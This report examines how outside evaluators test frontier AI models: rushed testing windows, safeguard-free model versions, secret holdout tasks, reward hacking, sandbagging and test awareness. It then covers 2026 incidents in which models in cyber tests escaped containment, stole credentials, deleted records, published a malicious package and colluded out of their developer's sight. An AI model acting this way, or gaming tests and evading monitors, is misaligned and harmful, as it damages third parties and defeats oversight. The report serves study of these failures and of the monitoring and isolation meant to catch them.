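Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access as leverage over a current evaluation.

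An evaluators' standard also cannot make a developer allow enough time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release in September 2026. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received only four business days, or six calendar days.

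Other evaluators face similar pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, also far less than 20 business days. Without the disclosure under AEF-1, nobody outside the two organisations would know how short the Astra test was. But readers of the results learn this only after the developer has made its decision.

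### Why do evaluators want a model without safeguards?

An evaluator can ask for a version of the model with both trained refusals and classifiers, with only the trained refusals, or with neither. Developers call the last version "helpful-only" because it answers any request, including harmful ones. SecureBio calls it "railfree".

| Version tested | What the evaluator can learn | What can still mislead |
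|---|---|---|
| All safeguards on | How well the protections work for the public product | A refusal can hide a capability |
| Classifiers off, trained refusals on | What the model does when a request gets past the classifiers | The model may still refuse difficult tasks |
| Helpful-only | What the model can do if its protections fail | The version differs from the one the public will use |

Evaluators ask for helpful-only versions of a model because safeguards can fail after release. A user may find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs to know beforehand how bad the consequences would be. Refusals also make scores hard to interpret, because a model gets zero whether it refuses a task or can't do it.

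SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows the difference. OpenAI disabled its biological classifiers for the tests and provided both the intended launch version of the model and a helpful-only version. SecureBio asked both to design genetic sequences that would evade DNA screening. The launch version refused. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task and evaded one commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts. The result is less alarming because the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. Still, testing only the launch version would not have revealed this capability.

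SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after the model's limited release. It used BioTIER, a set of prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. For a developer, weak refusals are more urgent to fix when the model also has a high capability score. Each prompt is a single request, and building a weapon would take many difficult steps, so the results don't mean that a third of attempts to build one would succeed.

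Evaluators need to count refusals carefully. In the April tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave part of the answer anyway. On one protein-design task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned points. Software that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have wrongly recorded the model as completely safe.

Developers limit this access because of the risk of a leak. The Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need, and only after showing they can protect it. By default, OpenAI provides models that are intended for the public or ready for production, and it gives deeper access when a test requires it. It also lowers safeguards for some cyber evaluations. Two of these evaluations led to incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of the test (OpenAI, 2026).

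### Tasks, experts and secret questions

SecureBio combines three kinds of test. The simplest are question-and-answer benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. Agentic benchmarks give the model tools and a longer task, such as reproducing a biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. Finally, experts explore the model by hand. For GPT-5.5, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to it.

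A score of 52% on the virology test is hard to interpret without a comparison, so SecureBio gives the same kinds of questions to human specialists. GPT-5.5 outscored all of them. The comparison is useful but inexact, because specialists often answer only some of the questions, while the model answers them all. On another SecureBio benchmark, the only expert who outscored the model had answered just two questions.

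SecureBio keeps some tasks secret from everyone, including developers. If questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model can repeat them from memory, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. A developer that knew which dangerous questions to expect could also train the model to refuse those questions. The model's score would then understate what it can do and make it look safer than it is.

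The secret tasks are called a holdout set, and SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it has shared. If a model gets 70% on the shared tasks and 50% on equally difficult holdout tasks, the most likely explanation is that it was trained on some of the shared ones. SecureBio also puts canary strings, unique sequences of characters, into its files so it can search for leaked copies. For its other private tests, it withholds the solutions from developers and reports only summary statistics, so that a developer can't work out which questions the model failed and train it on them. Its contracts forbid training on any of the material.

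When test questions are secret, the developer can't spot badly written ones, and outside scientists can't check whether the test measures what it is supposed to. Questions are also hard to keep secret from a developer when the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI has offered "zero-data retention where needed", which would address this second problem if the evaluator trusts the arrangement.

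### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. It depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may fail a long hacking task in a simple harness but complete it in one that preserves important details as the conversation grows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports this effect for GPT-5.5 on the company's own cyber tests.

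Test results also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) the model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A test that stops at 10 million tokens therefore doesn't measure what a well-funded attacker could do with more. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound.

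The right set-up depends on the claim:

- To estimate what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a budget that a capable user could afford.
- To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant, and use the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should build the strongest attack that the expected adversary could build, and no stronger.

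METR's time-horizon tests follow the approach for comparisons. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing. It runs every model in a batch with a small set of standard harnesses, and when it changed its task suite and infrastructure, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up. In a different kind of exercise, the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, and built a custom harness to reapply it after each block. Testers who typed in tricks one at a time might have judged the safeguards much stronger.

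OpenAI shares elicitation advice with evaluators and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This is sensible because OpenAI knows its models best and many users will rely on Codex, but it also gives the company some influence over the test of its own model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI but reports that it kept control of the method. The model scored about 68% on World-Class Bio, one of SecureBio's question-and-answer benchmarks, with or without Codex. A harness like Codex probably matters much more for long tasks than for question-and-answer tests.

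### Which successes and failures are real?

Software can score many tasks, but somebody still has to read a sample of the runs because a model sometimes gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking.

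A model can also fail a task for reasons other than a lack of ability. The task may have a missing file, an unreliable tool or a wrong answer key, in which case even a perfect model would fail it. The model may also refuse or sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse than it can. OpenAI wants evaluators to look for all of these problems in every assessment and to state how the confirmed cases changed the score.

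The next difficulty is chance. Models don't behave identically each time, so evaluators run a task repeatedly. SecureBio ran most of its GPT-5.5 tests at least ten times. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that remains reasonably compatible with *n* failures is the one that makes this chance 5%:

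upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After ten straight failures, the model might still succeed up to about a quarter of the time. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes roughly 60 straight failures. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives a hypothetical example of how a launch can make this worse. A company plans ten trials, technical problems spoil three, and it reports five rather than delay the release. If all five are failures, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 45% instead of 26%.

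Even a 5% success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the rate. If each attempt costs $40, the expected cost is about $800 per success, which would not deter many criminals.

The figures in the table are arithmetic, not SecureBio's results for Astra. An evaluator with a short testing window can still do many runs, because computers can do them in parallel, but can't speed up the human work as much. Experts need time to read the runs, repair broken tasks, try a better harness when the model gets stuck, and investigate anything strange. With four days instead of 20, an evaluator will probably have to skip some of this work and may never find out that a failed task was broken.

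More runs also can't make up for too few tasks. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin is too narrow to include the effect of which 322 questions were chosen, so it presumably reflects only variation between repeated runs. A different set of equally good questions could easily have changed the score by a couple of points. Similarly, 60 failures at one hacking task are good evidence about that task but weak evidence about hacking in general.

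### Developer review and publication

SecureBio shows its reports to the developer before publication. The developer may flag confidential business information for removal but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It corrects errors publicly.

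OpenAI's terms give the developer more power than this. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A developer may never release a helpful-only version, so an evaluator on these terms could need permission to publish findings about it even after the ordinary model is on sale. OpenAI has evidently allowed such findings to be published, since SecureBio published the DNA screening result. The excerpts are only illustrative, and SecureBio's contract may differ.

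Developers also summarise outside tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, but these often give few details of how evaluators reached the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to fix this, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM covers what a developer's report should disclose about an evaluation, but not the conditions under which an outsider carries it out, which AEF-1 covers. A developer could therefore follow STREAM and still allow only four days for the test, though readers would be better able to judge the result.

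The list of what to report in OpenAI's playbook includes the claim the evaluator is testing, the nature of the tasks, the exact model and safeguards, the harness, the budget and the checks for false results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives several purposes for disclosure, including helping readers see an evaluation's limits and letting other evaluators replicate it where feasible. NAAIMES (2026), a network of ten members including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, has produced best practices for third-party evaluators, and UK AISI expects them to make evaluations easier to compare.

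Evaluators can't always disclose everything. A detailed report on how a model evaded DNA screening could help someone repeat it, and published questions can end up in the next model's training data. SecureBio's rule is to state whether its redactions affect the conclusions, which is a reasonable compromise, although readers can't check the redacted material.

### What do the suppliers offer?

The best-known evaluators specialise, so a developer can't simply replace one with another.

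| Supplier | Main subject | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, including AI research | An estimate of how long a task the model can complete, comparable across models |
| SecureBio | Biology | Knowledge and agentic benchmarks, expert comparisons, manual testing and a refusal test |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | Tests of offensive hacking ability |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Tests of whether a model misleads people, hides its abilities or undermines oversight |
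| Consultancies, such as Faculty and Deloitte | Varies by project | Specialist staff and help with designing custom tests |

OpenAI has used the first four, and for GPT-5 it used outside tests in all four subjects. Consultancies are better suited to what the Forum calls supplementation, where the developer needs more staff or expertise for its own test. They sometimes work with the specialists. *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's evaluations, credits Deloitte and Signature Science with helping SecureBio develop virology tasks for Claude Mythos Preview.

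Some suppliers also work for public bodies. The European Commission has chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing biology tests, write new ones, measure how human experts perform for comparison, and build the software to run the tests. Government work like this could let an evaluator spread the cost of a good benchmark over several customers and depend less on any one developer.

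### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators increasingly worry that a model will recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove what it had learned. A model trying to protect itself would therefore have had a reason to fail, but GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third task.

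Apollo also read the model's reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before answering. In 52% of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag here, but weaker evidence of how it would behave if it saw no sign of a test, since a model that recognises a test of its honesty may have a reason to be honest.

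OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5, which makes such findings possible. But reading the reasoning can catch only suspicions that the model writes down. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

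This problem affects some conclusions more than others. A model that writes a working exploit during a test can write one, whatever it believed about the test. If it fails, the evaluator has to rule out sandbagging, bad luck, a weak harness and a broken task before concluding that it lacks the ability. Evidence of good behaviour is the least reliable, since a model can behave well because it expects someone to check. In an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

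Evaluators disagree about how informative their results are. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks tests are getting less accurate as systems become more complex, because a test of several cooperating agents has many more sources of variation than a test of one chatbot. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agrees that results are very hard to generalise beyond the specific settings of a test. But he believes there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't doing it in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

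## What happened when one vendor's test environments were open to the internet?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests run by Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The test machines were connected to the internet, though the developers believed they were not.

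Anthropic found the problem because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started checking records of its past tests on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. On 27 July it told Irregular, which hadn't known about the open connection.

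| Developer | When the tests ran | How it learned of the problem | When it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, with a fourth incident on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not published | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

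*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) gives the dates for Google, and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* gives the date of Meta's test. Constantin places all the incidents in May, which doesn't match the dates Anthropic and Meta have given for theirs.

Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. It missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material for METR, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Those transcripts contained the January incident, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

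### What the models did

In the July case whose effects Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. Over four runs it took login credentials, got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The model took the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

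The other developers have published less. OpenAI says that its model exploited a website with the same name as the fictional target and operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed another company's internal systems. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems but halted the attack after recognising a real website.

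The known damage is fairly limited, but the victims might not have noticed if there had been more. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

### Who was supposed to isolate the tests?

Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic was therefore describing a network it didn't control, and neither company made sure the description was true.

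Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but doesn't explain what each side had understood. Irregular deliberately allows internet access in some tests, because real attackers have it, so an open connection may not have looked like an obvious mistake to its staff. Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular more directly, calling the cause "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular accepted responsibility for the open connection, but also said that its clients' software configuration had interfered with communication between the companies, according to Globes' *הסטארט-אפ שהמודלים "ברחו לו" בדרך לגיוס בשווי של 1.5 מיליארד ד'*.

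Even if the vendor is to blame, it is still unclear what the client should have checked. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its ability to detect unusual activity in real time, and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

The false statement in Anthropic's prompt made the open connection more dangerous, because a model told it is offline has a reason to treat every website it finds as part of the exercise. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the shared name included internal addresses for the target, but they didn't forbid Claude from looking elsewhere just by including those addresses. In two of the three incidents disclosed in July, Claude started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the practice target.

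### Why did nobody notice?

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of those runs, it would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six. A 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. The affected runs also had long transcripts, each covering between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Irregular also points out that a hacking test produces logs full of attacks, so ordinary security software raises alarms about behaviour the test is meant to produce. Someone reading the logs can recognise an attack on a real target only if they know which targets are fictional.

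The open connection would have been much easier to find than the attacks, because it was presumably available in every run of an affected environment, whether or not the model used it. Anyone who tried to open an outside website from inside the environment before the first run would probably have discovered the mistake in minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the runs live.

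Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. It had started a company-wide security effort in April, but according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### How much was the models' fault?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this.

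By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

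Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A clear rule about permitted targets might therefore have prevented the worst of the July incidents, but it is less certain that such a rule would have stopped Mythos 5.

Newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what these simulated results imply for real systems.

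Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment was a problem of supplier management rather than model capability. Supplier management does explain why four companies had the same problem at once. But the September findings show that isolating the tests properly would have hidden a flaw in Mythos 5 without fixing it, and Anthropic admits that its own testing before release hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe.

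### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, which involved a malicious employee at a fictional company. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to real companies or websites, but it missed a little-known domain that matched this one.

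Irregular's description doesn't fully match Anthropic's account. Each of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July came from a different fictional scenario, and only one involved a shared name. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets did not depend on one. All three incidents depended on the open connection, so "one issue" fairly describes the cause, but "a single scenario" is too narrow. Irregular does say that its report focuses mainly on the first incident.

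The report also omits the number of incidents. Irregular refers to "a handful of cases" and a rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but doesn't say how many simulations it ran, so readers can't calculate the count. That rate would allow almost 50 incidents in half a million simulations, but at most one in 20,000.

On 7 August, when the public knew of three affected developers, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether there were others. Irregular has since confirmed that it told the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google. It may have had a duty not to name a client, but it could have given the number of developers affected. In its report, Irregular also claims that it waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. Those customers can't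 have included Google unless Irregular added that line later.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation at a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November. According to EconoTimes, he said that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem that day. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, since the affected tests ran from January to July. Lahav also cited time pressure, as Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. That deadline could easily explain one rushed set-up, but it explains less well why nobody caught the fault for about six months.

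### One supplier and four customers

To see how sharing a supplier changes the risk, suppose that each vendor has a 5% chance each year of leaving its test environment open to the internet, and that this affects every client of that vendor.

| | Four developers with separate vendors | Four developers with one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number affected each year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 18.5% | 5% |
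| Chance that all four are affected | 1 in 160,000 | 5% |

Sharing a vendor doesn't increase the average number of affected developers, and it makes a year without any incident more likely. But an incident at a shared vendor affects every developer that uses it, and the whole industry can lose the same tests at once, as when Irregular paused the affected evaluations.

A target's owner can also face repeated attacks. Irregular says that the incident involved a few of its customers and that different models attacked the small website's domain. One naming mistake therefore seems to have exposed the site's owner to attacks by several companies' models.

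A shared vendor can fix a fault for all its clients at once, and one client's discovery can protect the others. This worked reasonably well in July, when Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after Anthropic had raised the problem. But it depends on the vendor passing on the warning and on at least one client looking for the problem, which in this case had existed since at least January.

Irregular doesn't seem to have suffered much commercially. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. Globes also reported that Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, although the deal wasn't complete. Irregular's response may have impressed clients, but they also have few comparable suppliers to choose from.

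### What changed before testing resumed?

Anthropic ended its pause on external cyber evaluations by 31 August, at most 39 days after it began. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
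- Before the real runs, the evaluator has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that the task is solvable, because models that can't reach the intended target tend to look for another one.
- The prompt lists what the model may and may not do. It should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet.
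- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits. This exception is sensible because a test without internet access could underestimate what an attacker can do with the model.

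Anthropic also built its own classifier to block escape attempts and unexpected internet access before the model can act. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is encouraging, but incidents that have already been studied are easier to catch than new ones. Separate monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to monitor network traffic too, since that check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

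Irregular disabled the affected test and is expanding its manual review of what models do. It plans to document each test's set-up with its clients and to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the first check. It also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, but hadn't announced a publication date by early November. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testing, including isolation, monitoring and incident reporting.

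METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that models had hacked third parties.

### OpenAI's own test environment failed too

Having developers run dangerous tests themselves would not eliminate the risk. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted Anthropic's review, came from an internal OpenAI evaluation.

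| | Irregular's environments | OpenAI's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended connection | None | Only through software for installing approved packages |
| How the models got out | The internet connection was open | They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that software |
| What they wanted | The flag | The solutions to the test |
| What might have stopped them | A simple connection check | Stronger isolation and live monitoring |

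OpenAI describes the environment as "highly isolated", but its models combined several weaknesses to get out of it and into Hugging Face's live systems. As in Irregular's tests, the developer had turned off its usual cyber classifiers. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had also used an internal messaging board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge.

OpenAI's failure differed from Irregular's because OpenAI ran its test in-house and had no outside evaluator to misunderstand. A connection check would have found Irregular's mistake but not an unknown flaw in software that was working as intended. OpenAI still relied on a supplier, and it acknowledges that another company made the flawed software.

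When Anthropic checked its internal tests in August, it also found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

How closely a test is monitored may matter more than who runs it. In a separate UK AI Security Institute evaluation that started on 25 July, models had internet access by design, and some took unauthorised actions against real people and services. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of its detection.

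## Can an evaluator be independent of the developer it depends on?

METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is useful only if METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. But METR can't begin without Anthropic's transcripts, and Anthropic decides who sees them. Access is one of four ways an evaluator can depend on a developer. The evaluator may also take the developer's money, do other business with it, or employ people with personal ties to it.

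| | METR | SecureBio | Faculty, part of Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None from AI companies | Costs covered in some engagements | Anthropic pays directly |
| Access | Needs unreleased models, and uses commercial ones without paying the full cost | Needs unreleased models | Needs Anthropic's internal systems and staff |
| Other business with the developer | None that critics have raised | None that critics have raised | Accenture uses Claude and helps other companies adopt it |

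Refusing payment removes only one source of dependence. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of some computing power incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose access to much of what it studies.

Personal ties are harder to measure. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent, citing its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, but this doesn't address the personal ties. An evaluator can keep a former Anthropic employee off an Anthropic assessment, but it would struggle to find experienced staff who know nobody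 at any major developer, because the field is small.

Access probably matters most, since an evaluator can replace a donor but can get Claude's training records only from Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He blames this imbalance for the rushed testing that SecureBio and others have experienced.

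### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers red-teaming, tests of safeguards, and assessments of whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Working inside the company should let the evaluators observe a model during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which testing the finished model cannot establish.

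Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, or at least $200 million a year each. Accenture's fee is separate, and neither company has published it. The planned investment is large for this field. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which it presented as enough for a range of ambitious projects.

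Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Anthropic says it is paying in the meantime because the work is urgent and no settled funding system exists. This is reasonable for a first year, but Anthropic has not set a date for the arrangement to end.

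Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem for its independence. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on Claude. Accenture also planned to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers, according to TechInformed. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's largest deployment of the tool.

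A damaging report from Faculty could therefore hurt sales at another part of Accenture. Accenture also has some leverage, since Anthropic won't want to lose such a large customer, and as a customer it has its own reasons to want faults found. But it has trained 30,000 people on Anthropic's product, which gives it a strong interest in that product's reputation. When NPR asked both companies about the conflict of interest, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't mention it.

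On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.
- The evaluator accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

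Accenture fails the second condition, and having business across the industry doesn't help. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. The minimum conditions allow the direct developer funding that attracted the headlines, provided the fee is fixed and doesn't depend on what Faculty finds.

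### Which evaluators have been embedded since?

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

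| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A month after the Accenture announcement, Faculty evidently didn't yet have the access that had made the announcement interesting, and it had less access than METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic.

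Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are much better than those for METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, when non-disclosure agreements gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders.

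Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two are similar in that the outsiders have a desk and a laptop inside the company. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and invited it voluntarily.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

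| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run, a smaller scope than METR had proposed |
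| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

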